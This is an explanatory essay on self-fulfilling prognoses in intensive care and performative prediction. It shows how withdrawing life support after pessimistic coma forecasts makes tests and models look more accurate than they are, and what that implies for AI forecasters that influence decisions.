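# Self-fulfilling prognosis in medicine as evidence about AI predictors that influence decisions

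## What a self-fulfilling prognosis is and how prognoses are scored

A prognosis is a forecast of how a patient will fare. It is self-fulfilling when people act on it and their action makes the forecast outcome more likely. The sociologist Robert Merton coined the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" in 1948, and one of his examples was an imaginary bank that collapses because depositors hear a groundless rumour of its collapse and withdraw their savings. In medicine the problem is most serious in intensive care, where doctors forecast whether an unconscious patient will recover and may stop life-sustaining treatment if the forecast is bad enough.

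*Can we learn from hidden mistakes?* (Mertens, King and colleagues, 2021) describes an invented patient, Hans, who is 62 when his heart suddenly stops. Doctors restart it, but his brain has gone without oxygen and he remains in a coma on life support. Tests over the next few days point to severe brain damage, and the doctors expect that if Hans ever wakes, he will have a lasting disorder of consciousness and an extremely poor quality of life. The doctors and his family decide together to withdraw life support, and Hans dies. His file now contains a forecast of a poor outcome followed by a poor outcome, and it would contain the same even if he would have woken up and gone home given another two weeks.

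In the 2025 cohort study *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest*, 1,431 of 2,391 comatose cardiac arrest survivors (59.8%) died after doctors limited or withdrew life support.

Three conditions make Hans's case possible. First, somebody acts on the forecast. Second, the action affects the outcome, as switching off a ventilator does. Third, nobody can see what would have happened to the same patient under the decision not taken, which is called the unobserved alternative. An influential predictor is any person, test or model whose forecasts change decisions that affect the forecast outcome. Hans's doctors are one example.

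A self-negating forecast instead leads people to prevent the outcome it predicts. For example, a woman who learns that she carries a BRCA mutation, which raises the risk of breast cancer, may have both breasts removed and so never develop the disease. Mertens (2024), in *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine*, points out that diagnostic and prognostic tests are normally meant to work this way, since people look for bad news so that they can prevent what it predicts.

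### The decisions and the scores

Withdrawal of life support, which researchers abbreviate as WLST, means stopping treatment that keeps a patient alive, such as removing the breathing tube from someone who cannot breathe adequately without it. A do-not-resuscitate order is narrower. It means staff should not attempt resuscitation if the patient's heart stops, but should continue all other treatment, such as antibiotics for pneumonia. A pessimistic forecast can fulfil itself through either decision, though the order directly affects the outcome only if the heart stops.

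Researchers grade prognoses mainly by three measures. The false-positive rate matters most for coma. A "positive" is a predicted poor outcome, so if 100 patients recover and the test had predicted a poor outcome for 3 of them, the rate is 3%. Discrimination is how well a model ranks patients by risk, and it is usually measured by the AUC (area under the curve). For a randomly chosen pair of patients, one who died and one who lived, the AUC is the chance that the model gave the higher risk to the one who died. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. Calibration is how closely the stated probabilities match what happens. If a model is well calibrated, about 30 in 100 patients given a 30% risk of death die. Halving every risk from such a model would leave its ranking and AUC unchanged, but patients would then die at about twice the predicted rate.

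Clinical guidelines set thresholds for these measures. Under the *Guidelines for Neuroprognostication in Comatose Adult Survivors of Cardiac Arrest*, a single test counts as "reliable" only if its false-positive rate is 3% or less in most eligible studies, with the upper end of the 95% confidence interval no higher than 10%. A "reliable" prediction model needs an AUC above 0.8 and no sign of miscalibration in new patients. A "moderately reliable" test can have a false-positive rate of up to 5%, and a "moderately reliable" model needs an AUC above 0.7. The evidence must also pass a quality assessment that includes risk of bias.

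All of these numbers compare forecasts with recorded outcomes, and a self-fulfilling prognosis helps to write the record. Some invented figures show how much this can matter. Suppose a test flags 100 of 200 comatose patients as hopeless. If everyone stayed on life support, 10 of the flagged patients and 60 of the others would recover, which gives a false-positive rate of 10 in 70, or about 14%. No guideline would accept that. Now suppose doctors withdraw life support from every flagged patient. All 100 die, the only people who recover are the 60 whom the test never flagged, and the recorded false-positive rate is 0 in 60. The test is no better than it was. Ten people who would have recovered are dead, and its score has gone from disqualifying to perfect. Real doctors seldom follow one test so rigidly, and real distortions are therefore smaller, but they run in the same direction. (A related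 and more general result, the proof by van Amsterdam, Van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, concerns models that stay accurate while their use harms patients.)

Optimistic forecasts don't have this protection. When the tests look good, doctors continue treatment, and if the patient then does badly, everyone can see that the forecast was wrong. Hospital records therefore readily show undue optimism but rarely show undue pessimism. Mertens and colleagues worry that this could make doctors more pessimistic over time, with nothing to correct them. Doctors remember survivors whose lives neither the patient nor the family would have found acceptable, but they never meet the patients who would have recovered had treatment continued. The worry is plausible, but it rests on an argument about incentives, not on a measured change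 in doctors' judgement.

### How a true forecast can be faulty

The philosophers Owen King and Mayli Mertens think we should sometimes find fault with a prediction that came true. Their case rests on a distinction between two ways a forecast can fulfil itself, which Mertens illustrates with two more invented coma patients, Avery and Blake. Both get a poor prognosis, have life support withdrawn, and die. Avery would have died anyway, so the forecast changed only how the death came about. Mertens calls this an operative self-fulfilling prophecy. Blake would have survived without severe disability, so the forecast turned a good outcome into a bad one. Mertens calls this a transformative self-fulfilling prophecy.

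Merton's original definition covers only Blake, because it requires a belief that starts out false. There are two reasons to count Avery as well. The first is that a prognosis can cause a death that would have happened anyway, just as a punch can kill a boxer whose heart would have given out a minute later. The more important reason is that in practice nobody can tell which patient is Avery and which is Blake, so neither death is evidence about whether the test was right, even though it was right about Avery. As long as the records might include a patient like Blake, the deaths of patients like Avery can't be used to confirm the test.

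Wilkinson (2009), in *The self-fulfilling prophecy in intensive care*, defines a self-fulfilling prophecy slightly differently, as a prediction that independently raises the probability of its outcome. He suggests that "self-reinforcing" would suit intensive care better, since almost all of these patients had a real chance of dying whatever the forecast. Mertens objects that in Avery's case the withdrawal replaced the brain injury as the cause of death, so it reinforced nothing. The disagreement hardly matters for scoring a test, because both accept that the deaths look alike afterwards.

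King and Mertens (2023), in *Self-fulfilling Prophecies in Practical and Automated Prediction*, use a story about policing to show how a forecast can come true and still be faulty. A city buys software that predicts crime hotspots, but a bug makes its predictions essentially random. One police captain sends extra officers to each predicted hotspot. More officers record more crime, so at the end of the month the predictions look good. A second captain uses the same predictions only to assign the hard shifts, without changing how heavily any area is patrolled. She finds no more crime in the hotspots than in comparable places and starts asking what is wrong with the software. A third keeps officers away from the hotspots to spare them stress, and also sees the predictions fail. Only the first captain, whose response fulfilled the predictions, had no reason to doubt them. King and Mertens call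 such cases "errors without error signals".

The captain also made what King and Mertens call a process mistake. She treated recorded crime as independent of her patrols, when they were partly producing it. They note that Hans's doctors need not make this mistake. Everyone at the bedside knows that withdrawal will end in death. But awareness alone is not a remedy, because a doctor who fully understands self-fulfilment still cannot find out whether Hans would have woken.

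A doctor who has seen fifty patients die after a test predicted death and treatment was withdrawn may come to trust the test more, even though those deaths carry no information about its accuracy. If engineers then train a prediction model on the same patients' records, every wrong prediction hidden by the withdrawal of treatment is labelled as correct, and the model learns the doctors' past judgements along with their errors.

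Mertens and colleagues write that researchers can "never" rely on feedback from predictions that fulfil themselves. This is very nearly right about an individual death, but it is too strong if it means that nobody can check the test at all, as their own recommendations show. Researchers can learn what the test missed from patients in countries where doctors rarely withdraw life support, from patients whose families refuse withdrawal, and from the occasional patient who goes on breathing after the ventilator is removed. Pathologists can also examine the brain after death. All of these sources have weaknesses, most obviously that patients who stay on treatment may differ from those who don't, but they provide a kind of evidence that Hans's own file cannot contain.

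### Why withdrawal can still be right

Few writers on the subject think doctors should keep everyone on life support until the forecasts have been tested, mainly because death is not the only outcome patients fear. *Burying our mistakes* (Graham, 2020) bases this objection on a patient's right to refuse any treatment, which a relative or other surrogate can exercise for someone who is unconscious. Many people would refuse treatment if it meant surviving with severe disability, or spending months in hospital for a small chance of avoiding it. Continuing to treat them to test the prognosis would impose the outcome they wanted to avoid. For similar reasons, Wilkinson considers it inappropriate to randomise patients with an apparently poor prognosis to continued treatment or withdrawal.

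Wilkinson gives an example in which death after withdrawal of treatment has a value of 0, survival without impairment 1, severe impairment −0.5, and death after a long hospital stay −0.3. If treatment continues, the last two outcomes each have a 10% chance, so together they contribute 0.1 × (−0.5) + 0.1 × (−0.3) = −0.08. Withdrawal is then the better choice whenever the chance of survival without impairment is below 8%. A patient who dreaded disability more would set the threshold higher, and one who would accept almost any life would set it lower or have none. So a decision to withdraw can be right for a given patient even though some patients like them would have recovered. Wilkinson expresses this by separating what doctors ought to do given the evidence, which is the only one of the two that can guide a bedside decision, from what they ought to do if they knew all the facts.

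He also shows that some self-fulfilment results simply from respecting refusals of treatment. If patients with severe organ failure have a 1% chance of surviving with full treatment, and only one family in ten wants to continue, survival in the group falls to 0.1%, even if nobody has done anything wrong.

Timing makes the choice harder. In the first days after a severe brain injury, a patient usually depends on machines and will die quickly if they are stopped. Later the patient may be stable enough to live without them in a condition they would have hated, and families fear leaving them that way. Graham thinks this fear causes too many early deaths. He proposes that doctors treat aggressively at first whenever the prognosis is uncertain and the patient's wishes are unknown, then withdraw treatment, including artificial feeding, once it is clear that the patient will not recover to an acceptable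 degree. This would also produce better evidence, because doctors would observe more patients for longer. But the proposal works only if families and courts accept late withdrawal, and Graham concedes that in some places they do not. It also exposes some patients to weeks of suffering that an early death would have spared them.

It is also not always clear whose wishes are being followed. Graham notes that surrogates often judge poorly what the patient would have wanted, and doctors may be no better at it. Rydvall and Lynöe (2008), in *Withholding and withdrawing life-sustaining treatment*, sent Swedish doctors and members of the public the same case of a severely ill patient, and 82.3% of the doctors would have withheld treatment, compared with 40.2% of the public. Only about half of the public sample replied, and answering a questionnaire is different from deciding for a relative. Still,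 a gap that wide suggests that a death counted as a correct prognosis may partly reflect the doctor's view of which lives are worth living.

The patient's wishes determine what to do with a probability, but somebody still has to estimate it. In Wilkinson's example, they must say whether the chance of a good recovery is 4% or 12%, and the figure will probably be too low if it comes from records in which many patients had treatment withdrawn. Wilkinson also describes parents whose baby is expected to be born at 22 or 23 weeks of pregnancy. Their doctors may tell them that all previous babies born so early have died, which can be true but misleading if staff withheld intensive care from most of those babies. The parents need a conditional forecast, which predicts the outcome under each possible decision. In this case, it would give the chance of survival with full treatment and the chance without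 it.

The same need arises wherever a forecast feeds into a decision. A low credit score makes borrowing more expensive, which makes default more likely. General-purpose AI forecasters, usually built on language models, give probabilities for questions on any subject and could have such effects on a much larger scale. If a minister is told that a negotiation has a 5% chance of success, the minister may drop it, and the forecast will then look accurate. Medicine has decades of records on predictors that influence decisions, including attempts to find and correct their errors. It isn't obvious what those records can teach us about AI systems that advise governments, companies and other powerful decision-makers, because a hospital sees thousands of roughly similar patients and can sometimes learn from those it treated differently, whereas a government may face a given decision only once.

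## How a forecast can score well while its use does harm

The invented coma test in the previous section scored perfectly because doctors withdrew life support from every patient it flagged. A test's record can also improve a great deal when doctors withdraw life support from only some of the patients it flags.

### Two hundred patients

Suppose 200 patients are in a coma after cardiac arrest, and 100 of them show a bad sign, such as an abnormal brain scan. If doctors kept treating everyone, 20 of the 100 patients with the sign would recover, and so would 50 of the 100 without it. The sign carries some information, but it is a poor reason to stop treatment, because 20 of the 70 patients who would recover have it, a false-positive rate of 29%. The AUC is 0.66. For a sign that is either present or absent, the AUC is the average of the share of patients with a poor outcome who have the sign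 (80 of 130, or 62%) and the share of recovering patients who do not (50 of 70, or 71%).

Suppose doctors withdraw life support from 90 of the 100 patients with the sign and go on treating the other 10. If the potential recoveries are spread evenly, 18 of the 90 would have recovered with treatment but die instead. Two of the 10 who stay on treatment recover. The hospital then records 52 recoveries, and only 2 of those patients had the sign, so the recorded false-positive rate is 4%. The AUC rises to 0.81, because 98 of the 148 patients with a poor outcome had the sign and 50 of the 52 who recovered did not. If doctors withdraw life support from all 100, the recorded false-positive rate is zero.

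| Patients with the sign whose life support doctors withdraw | Deaths among patients who would have recovered | Recorded false-positive rate | Recorded AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 20/70 (29%) | 0.66 |
| 50 | 10 | 10/60 (17%) | 0.74 |
| 90 | 18 | 2/52 (4%) | 0.81 |
| 100 | 20 | 0/50 (0%) | 0.83 |

Withdrawing life support from 90 patients improves both the false-positive rate and the AUC. Under the coma guidelines' thresholds, the false-positive rate goes from disqualifying to "moderately reliable", and the AUC goes from too low for any model to high enough for a "reliable" one. Anyone applying the guidelines' assessment of bias should notice a case this blatant, but the numbers alone would meet the thresholds.

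The same arithmetic works for any test. If the true false-positive rate is f, and doctors withdraw treatment from a share w of flagged patients without regard to who would have recovered, the recorded rate is f(1 − w)/(1 − fw). As w grows, the recorded rate also depends more on chance, because all the evidence against the test comes from the few flagged patients who stay on treatment. If there are 10 of them, as in the example, and each has a 20% chance of recovery, the chance that none recovers is 0.8 to the tenth power, or about 11%. Roughly one hospital in nine would therefore record no false positives, even though it kept treating some flagged patients.

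The assumption most open to challenge is that recoveries are spread evenly. Doctors know more about a patient than one sign, and if they keep treating those with the best prospects, fewer potential survivors die. But with 20 potential survivors and only 10 patients kept on treatment, even perfect judgement would leave 10 avoidable deaths. The recorded false-positive rate would then be 17%, closer to the true rate but still well below it. Doctors may also choose partly on other grounds. In *Multimodal assessment improves neuroprognosis performance in clinically unresponsive critical-care patients*, the patients who died after withdrawal had more often been on a ventilator without a tracheostomy (a surgical opening in the neck for breathing), which makes it easier to decide to withdraw treatment. The researchers acknowledge that they could not remove the bias completely and that it typically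 makes tests look better than they are.

### When a harmful model keeps its score

The example concerns one sign and one drastic decision. Van Amsterdam and colleagues asked when the same thing can happen with any prediction model and any treatment. In their simple setting, patients differ in one feature with two values, such as a fast- or slow-growing tumour. Before the model is introduced, doctors treat either everyone or no one. Afterwards, they treat exactly the patients whose predicted probability exceeds some threshold.

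They call a model self-fulfilling if its AUC after deployment is at least as high as it was before, and harmful if, for patients with one value of the feature, outcomes are worse on average than under the old policy. "Self-fulfilling" here describes the score rather than any particular patient, so even a model that everyone ignores is self-fulfilling, because its AUC doesn't change. The interesting models meet both definitions.

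Their main example is a cancer centre that gives palliative radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage disease. The treatment has side effects, and experts advise the centre to use it less. The centre decides to reserve it for the patients likely to live longest, who have the most time to benefit, and builds a model that predicts six-month survival from tumour growth rate. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so they lose the treatment. But fast-growing tumours also respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre has withdrawn it from the patients it helped and still gives it to the others, who don't benefit.

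In a hypothetical example, 60 of 100 patients with slow-growing tumours survive six months with or without radiotherapy. Of 100 patients with fast-growing tumours, 40 survive with it and 20 without it. When everyone receives radiotherapy, the model's AUC is 0.60. Under the new policy, which withholds radiotherapy from patients with fast-growing tumours, 20 more people die within six months and the AUC rises to 0.71. Anyone who checked only the AUC would think the model was working better than expected.

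The example is hypothetical, but doctors already use prognostic scores for small cell lung cancer, such as the Manchester score, to avoid overtreating patients with a poor outlook. Whether this harms those patients depends on how much they would have gained from treatment, which a survival forecast does not measure.

A model can do harm and still score well under conditions that are not very demanding. Suppose doctors use the model to reserve treatment for patients with good forecasts, and the treatment doesn't reduce either group's chance of a good outcome. Then the AUC cannot fall. If doctors previously treated everyone, and the treatment was helping the patients who now lose it, the model is also harmful. The proof assumes that the mix of patients stays the same and that both good and bad outcomes occur in each group. The AUC doesn't fall because only one group's outcomes change, and if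 that group already had the worse prospects, worsening them widens the gap that the AUC measures.

Life support after cardiac arrest fits this pattern closely because it helps patients, and doctors withdraw it from those with the worst forecasts. In the theorem, doctors follow the threshold exactly, but the algebra holds whenever outcomes get worse in the group with poor forecasts and stay the same in the other group. It therefore also covers the doctors who withdrew life support from 90 patients in 100.

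These conditions do not depend on how accurate the model is. A model with an excellent AUC in historical data, confirmed in other hospitals, can be harmful and self-fulfilling just as easily as a weak one. Validation on past patients measures how well the model predicts outcomes under the old treatment policy, but the harm comes from the change to a new policy.

### Why the change in AUC is ambiguous

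Van Amsterdam and colleagues found that, under their assumptions, what a change in AUC implies depends on whom doctors treated before and whom they treat now, so a rise isn't always a bad sign.

| Whom doctors treat under the model | Whom they treated before | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with a good forecast | Everyone | Harm | Benefit |
| Patients with a good forecast | No one | Benefit | Harm |
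| Patients with a poor forecast | Everyone | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients with a poor forecast | No one | Harm | Benefit |

The radiotherapy centre used to treat everyone and now treats only patients with good forecasts, so the rise in the forecasts' AUC means that the change in treatment did harm. If the centre had previously treated no one, the same rise would mean that patients with good forecasts were doing even better with treatment than without it.

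A self-negating forecast can score badly while its use does good. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) gives the example of a model that predicts which patients will soon return to hospital after discharge, so that staff can take preventive steps. Suppose that without those steps 40% of high-risk patients and 20% of low-risk patients return. If staff then help the high-risk patients and only 20% of them return, the model's AUC drops from 0.62 to 0.50, the score of random guessing. A hospital that judged the model by its AUC might switch it off, even though acting on its predictions had halved readmissions among high-risk patients.

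Hospitals and regulators do judge models this way. Van Amsterdam and colleagues found that guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration and the European Medicines Agency proposed monitoring AI models already in use mostly by their predictive performance. The researchers would prefer a trial that gives the model to some randomly chosen caregivers and not others, then compares their patients' outcomes. They don't recommend their own table as a substitute for performance monitoring. It can help show afterwards whether a model did harm, but only if nothing else changed at the same time, and in a real hospital other policies and the general trend in outcomes usually change too.

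To test whether a harmful model needs extreme treatment effects to score well, the same researchers calculated results for more than 4,000 combinations of settings, in which treatment multiplied the odds of the outcome by between 0.4 and 2.5. They found harmful models with rising AUCs at moderate treatment effects, both when the two groups responded to treatment about equally and when treatment helped one group and hurt the other. In some settings the AUC rose by more than 0.1. These calculations are good evidence that the problem can occur without unusual conditions, but they don't show how many real models have it, because the researchers chose the settings themselves instead of sampling them from hospitals. Withdrawing a ventilator from someone who cannot breathe without it also affects survival far more strongly than any treatment in the calculations.

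The theorem also simplifies in the opposite direction, by assuming that the model's output determines who gets treated. *Evaluating Prediction Model Impact Using Observational Data* (2026) separates using a model, deciding on a treatment and delivering it, and points out that doctors may modify a recommendation or fail to carry out what they intended. Agreement between the doctor and the model doesn't show that the model had any influence either, since the doctor might have chosen the same treatment anyway. The less a model influences treatment, the less it can harm patients or distort its own record.

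### What calibration can catch

The AUC does not fall when the patients ranked lowest do worse than before. Calibration is more sensitive to this change. Suppose a model gives coma patients with the bad sign a 20% chance of recovery, which is correct as long as everyone stays on life support. Once doctors start withdrawing it from 90 in 100, only 2% recover, and the forecast is ten times too high. The radiotherapy model would also be badly calibrated, predicting 40% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours when only 20% were surviving.

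Van Amsterdam and colleagues turned this into a second theorem. Take a model that is calibrated on the historical data and leads doctors to treat the two groups of patients differently. It can stay calibrated after deployment only if, in each group, either doctors treat patients as they did before or the treatment makes no difference. The argument takes three steps:

1. If the model was calibrated before deployment, its forecast for each group equals that group's old outcome rate.
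2. If it is still calibrated afterwards, the same forecast equals the new outcome rate, so the two rates are equal.
3. The difference between the rates is the change in treatment multiplied by the effect of treatment. If the difference is zero, one of those must be zero.

So a model that is well calibrated at both times has not changed the average outcome of either group. Van Amsterdam and colleagues conclude that such a model is not useful for treatment decisions. Lasting calibration is therefore not proof of success, since a model that helped patients would have to lose its calibration by doing so.

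The theorem depends on the feature having only two values, which ensures that each forecast belongs to one group of patients. With more features, different kinds of patients can share a forecast, and their gains and losses can cancel out. Suppose a model gives both frail and robust patients a 40% chance of survival with treatment, and doctors stop treating everyone with that forecast. Survival falls to 20% among the robust patients, whom the treatment had helped, and rises to 60% among the frail ones, whom it had harmed. If the two kinds of patient are equally common, 40% still survive overall, so the model is still calibrated even though different patients now survive. Checking calibration separately for frail and robust patients would reveal the change, but only if someone had recorded frailty. Van Amsterdam and colleagues left features with more than two values to future work.

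They also assume that doctors treated everyone or no one before the model arrived, which is a poor description of intensive care, where doctors were withdrawing life support because of bad signs long before anyone built a model from the records. If 90 of every 100 patients with the sign already have treatment withdrawn, a model fitted to those patients will predict that 2% of them recover. When doctors adopt the model and carry on as before, 2% still recover and the model is perfectly calibrated. The model has changed nothing, but 18 of every 200 patients continue to die who could have recovered, and the doctors now have a well-calibrated model to support the practice.

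A hospital can reach the same position by carefully maintaining its model. Suppose its analysts notice that only 2% of patients given a 20% chance of recovery actually recover. They decide the model is too optimistic and refit it to recent patients. The new model correctly predicts 2%. The lower figure would probably remove any doubts doctors still had about withdrawing treatment from these patients.

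### Forecasts that match the outcomes they cause

Decades before hospitals had prediction models, economists were debating whether a forecast can be right about a world that reacts to it. In 1928, Oskar Morgenstern argued that economic forecasting was impossible with economic theory and statistics alone, as Hardt and Mendler-Dünner recount in *Performative Prediction* (2023). He thought any forecast published with enough authority would change what people did and so invalidate itself. One of his illustrations was Sherlock Holmes fleeing by train from Professor Moriarty. Whatever Holmes predicts Moriarty will do, Moriarty can foresee the prediction and do something else.

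In 1954 the economists Grunberg and Modigliani (*The Predictability of Social Events*) and, separately, Herbert Simon replied that a public forecast can still come true. If the outcome is a function R of the forecast, with both on a scale from 0 to 1, a correct public forecast is a number p for which R(p) = p. At least one such number exists if R is continuous, meaning that small changes in the forecast never make the outcome jump, because a continuous curve from the left side of a square to the right side has to meet the diagonal. Simon wrote about election forecasts, where sympathy for the underdog might mean that a candidate forecast to get a share p of the vote gets 0.6 − 0.2p. A forecast of 60% would then produce 48%, but a forecast of 50% would produce exactly 50%.

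The proof had limits even within economics. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that even in an otherwise well-behaved economy, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless it is based on a very narrow class of data. In medicine, the difficulty is instead that more than one forecast can be correct. Suppose a group of coma patients would have a 20% chance of recovery with continued care, and doctors withdraw life support whenever the forecast is below 5%. A 20% forecast is correct, because doctors keep treating and one patient in five recovers. A 0% forecast is also correct, because doctors stop treating and nobody recovers. Both are perfectly calibrated, and doctors could not tell from the outcomes after a 0% forecast that a 20% forecast would also have been correct.

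### Stable and optimal models

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, brought the problem into machine learning and gave it the name that researchers now use. Ordinary machine learning assumes that the data come from a fixed source. In performative prediction, the source depends on which model is in use. Write D(m) for the distribution of cases and outcomes that results from using model m, and Risk(a, D(b)) for the average error of model a on the data that result from using model b. There are then two ways in which a model can be the best:

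- Model s is performatively stable if Risk(s, D(s)) ≤ Risk(m, D(s)) for every alternative m. In words, no other model fits the data that s produces better than s does.
- Model o is performatively optimal if Risk(o, D(o)) ≤ Risk(m, D(m)) for every alternative m. In words, o has the lowest error when each model faces the data that it produces itself.

Both forecasts for the coma patients are stable, meaning that when doctors act on either one, no other number fits the resulting outcomes better. Their accuracy can be compared by squared error, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting a recovery as 1 and a death as 0. The 20% forecast has an error of 0.16, because it gives every patient the same chance when a fifth of them recover and the rest die. The 0% forecast has an error of zero, which makes it performatively optimal by this measure, even though every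 patient dies when doctors act on it.

An optimal model need not be calibrated. Perdomo and colleagues illustrate this with a coin whose bias depends partly on the forecast. In one version, the chance of heads is 70% plus a tenth of the amount by which the forecast exceeds 50%. A forecast of about 72.2% is stable because heads then comes up 72.2% of the time. The optimal forecast is 75%, although heads then comes up only 72.5% of the time. Exaggerating reduces the error because it makes the coin more lopsided and therefore easier to predict. The gain is tiny here (the squared error falls from 0.2006 to 0.2000), but it grows as forecasts have more influence.

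Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this the difference between learning and steering. A model can reduce its error by fitting the world as it is, or its use can push the world towards a state that is easier to predict. In the coma example, that state is death. Rewarding a predictor only for accuracy would therefore also reward steering.

Stable models have been compared to echo chambers, because the data that such a model produces never contradict it. Stability is much easier to check than optimality. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) explain in *Dissecting Performative Prediction* that an analyst can confirm that a model is stable by refitting it to the data that follow its use and seeing whether it changes. To confirm that it is optimal, the analyst would have to know what would have happened under every other model. In general, neither property implies the other.

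Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining leads to a stable model, and that under related conditions every stable model is close to an optimal one. The proofs assume that outcomes respond gradually, and not too strongly, to changes in the model. A threshold for withdrawing life support violates that assumption, because a drop in the forecast from 6% to 4% can lead doctors to withdraw treatment, after which the patient dies.

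### Calibrated forecasts that explain nothing

The results from the 1950s showed that correct public forecasts exist when outcomes respond continuously to the forecast, but gave no practical way to find them. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) provides a method that doesn't require continuity. The forecaster repeatedly makes a prediction, sees what happens and adjusts its prediction rule. For each new case, it then picks one of its past rules at random. The resulting forecasts are calibrated, overall and within any reasonable list of subgroups specified in advance, however people react to them. The remaining error shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of cases. But the method needs many cases in which people respond to forecasts in the same way, and in a hospital that would mean acting on the early, unreliable forecasts for real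 patients.

This answers Morgenstern's objection but also shows that calibration is too weak a standard. Perdomo describes an event whose probability is one percentage point above the forecast if the forecast is 50% or less, and one point below it if the forecast is higher, so no single forecast is ever right. A forecaster that switches at random between 50% and slightly more than 50% is right on average and passes the tests of calibration. But because it always gives practically the same number, while the event happens half the time, it explains none of the variance in outcomes. Its squared error is about 0.25, roughly the highest that any fixed forecast would have in this setting.

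A flat forecast of 0% would make the event happen 1% of the time, and a flat forecast of 100% would make it happen 99% of the time. Both would have a squared error of 0.01, which ties them for the best accuracy. If the event is a patient's death, almost everyone would live under the first forecast and almost everyone would die under the second.

Perdomo's theorem is compatible with the result of van Amsterdam and colleagues that a model calibrated both before and after deployment has changed nothing, because the theorem requires calibration only after people have the forecast. A forecast that meets this requirement may have changed a great deal, and comparing it with the outcomes it led to will not show how much.

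The whole framework has the same gap. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2024), in *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems*, point out that Perdomo and colleagues never consider the case in which nobody deploys a model. The theory only compares models with one another, so it cannot define the effect of using a model rather than none. A model could be stable, optimal and calibrated and still leave patients worse off than if their doctors had never seen it. The mathematics does allow models to be graded on the outcomes they bring about as well as on their accuracy, which would repair part of the gap. But somebody would then have to decide which outcomes count as good and estimate the outcomes of using each model.

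### From possibility to size

These theorems show that a forecast can score well while its use does serious harm. The place to look for this is where a treatment works, doctors withdraw it from patients with poor forecasts, and researchers judge the forecasts by what happens next. The formula for the coma test also gives a testable prediction. If two hospitals use the same sign on the same kind of patients, the one that withdraws life support more often should record fewer false positives. With the figures used above, a hospital that withdrew it from half of the flagged patients would record a rate of 17%, and one that withdrew it from 90% would record 4%.

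Theory cannot show how often this happens or how many patients it affects. The hospital that withdrew treatment from 90 patients recorded 2 false positives among 52 recoveries. Without the assumption that recoveries were evenly spread, those records are consistent with any true false-positive rate from 4%, if none of the 90 could have recovered, to 65% (92 of 142), if all of them could have. Narrowing that range requires evidence from outside the records. For example, the experts in *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest* judged that nearly two thirds of the patients who died after withdrawal had had some chance of recovery.

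## Accuracy studies after cardiac arrest: how errors stayed hidden

In 1985, Levy and colleagues published a large study, conducted at several hospitals, of how to predict recovery from a coma caused by lack of oxygen. They examined 210 resuscitated patients on the day of admission and at intervals over the next two weeks. According to Sandroni and D'Arrigo (2017), in *Neurologic Prognostication*, none of the 52 patients whose pupils did not react to light at the first examination had recovered a year later. Nor had any of the 70 patients who, on day 2 or 3, responded to pain with an abnormal bending of the arms or a worse response.

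Some doctors came to treat such signs as certain predictors. Relias Media's *Anoxic Damage to the Human Brain*, a commentary on a 1998 review of the evidence, put the risk of death or a vegetative state at 100% for patients who still had either of two bad signs after three days. Its editor wrote that doctors must promptly share this information with families.

The first systematic guideline was *Practice parameter* (2006), by Wijdicks, Hijdra and colleagues, which the American Academy of Neurology published after a review of four decades of studies. It called the prognosis "invariably poor" if, three days after the arrest, a comatose patient's pupils do not react, or the patient does not blink when a doctor touches the eye, or pain produces no movement or only a reflex straightening of the limbs. The false-positive rate for these signs was 0%, with a 95% confidence interval from 0 to 3%.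 In the Academy's press release, *Guideline Helps Predict Outcome in Comatose Survivors after CPR* (2006), Wijdicks said that certain tests "have a false positive rate of zero", so there was "virtually no chance" of wrongly predicting a poor outcome. He added that families might prefer to withdraw critical care if severe disability was very likely, so the figures were meant for people who would act on them.

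### What happened to each sign

Besides the pupils, blinking (the corneal reflex) and the response to pain, the guideline covered four signs. Myoclonus is sudden involuntary jerking, called status myoclonus when the whole body jerks continuously for half an hour or more. An EEG records the brain's electrical activity, and one bad pattern is burst suppression, in which bursts of activity alternate with almost none. Evoked potentials show whether signals from the body reach the brain. A technician stimulates a nerve at each wrist and looks for a wave called N20, which normally appears over the cortex about 20 milliseconds later. The fourth sign, NSE (neuron-specific enolase), is a protein that damaged nerve cells release into the blood.

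By 2006 hospitals were beginning to cool patients to about 33°C for a day after cardiac arrest to protect the brain, and researchers started checking whether the old prognostic signs were still reliable. NEJM Clinician described an early study of only 37 patients at a single centre. Aline Bouwes and colleagues later followed 391 cooled patients in ten Dutch hospitals, as reported in HealthDay's *Care protocol for comatose patients may need revision*. In 2014 a European panel of resuscitation and intensive care experts reviewed the evidence for an advisory statement, and Sandroni and D'Arrigo summarise its figures. MDedge then reported results from NORCAST, a Norwegian study. The table compares these later error rates with those of 2006. Ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals, and figures without a named study come from the 2014 review.

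| Sign of a poor outcome | False-positive rate in 2006 | Later false-positive rates | Main reasons for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No movement, or only reflex straightening, in response to pain | 0% (0–3) | 27% (12–48) without cooling; 10% in the Dutch study | A different definition of the rate; sedatives and muscle relaxants |
| Pupils do not react | 0% (0–3) | 0% without cooling (0–8) and with it (0–2); 1% in the Dutch study | Little change |
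| No blink | 0% (0–3) | 5% (0–25) without cooling; 4% (1–7) with it | Sedatives and muscle relaxants; inconsistent testing |
| Early myoclonus | 0% (0–3) for continuous jerking | With cooling, 0.5% (0–3) for status myoclonus and 5% (3–8) for any jerks | Inconsistent names and definitions |
| No N20 wave on either side | About 0% | 3% during cooling and 0% after rewarming in the Dutch study | Electrical noise in some recordings |
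| NSE above 33 micrograms per litre | 0% (0–3) | 38% in NORCAST | A cut-off that was too low |
| EEG with burst suppression or epileptic activity | Too inaccurate to rely on | 7% in NORCAST | The guideline had never claimed a rate of zero |

Unreactive pupils and a missing N20 still looked nearly as reliable as before, but the old NSE cut-off would have wrongly predicted a poor outcome for more than a third of the patients who recovered. Status myoclonus also looked almost as reliable in 2014 as in 2006, although doctors had published several case reports of patients who had it and recovered well.

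### Errors in the tests

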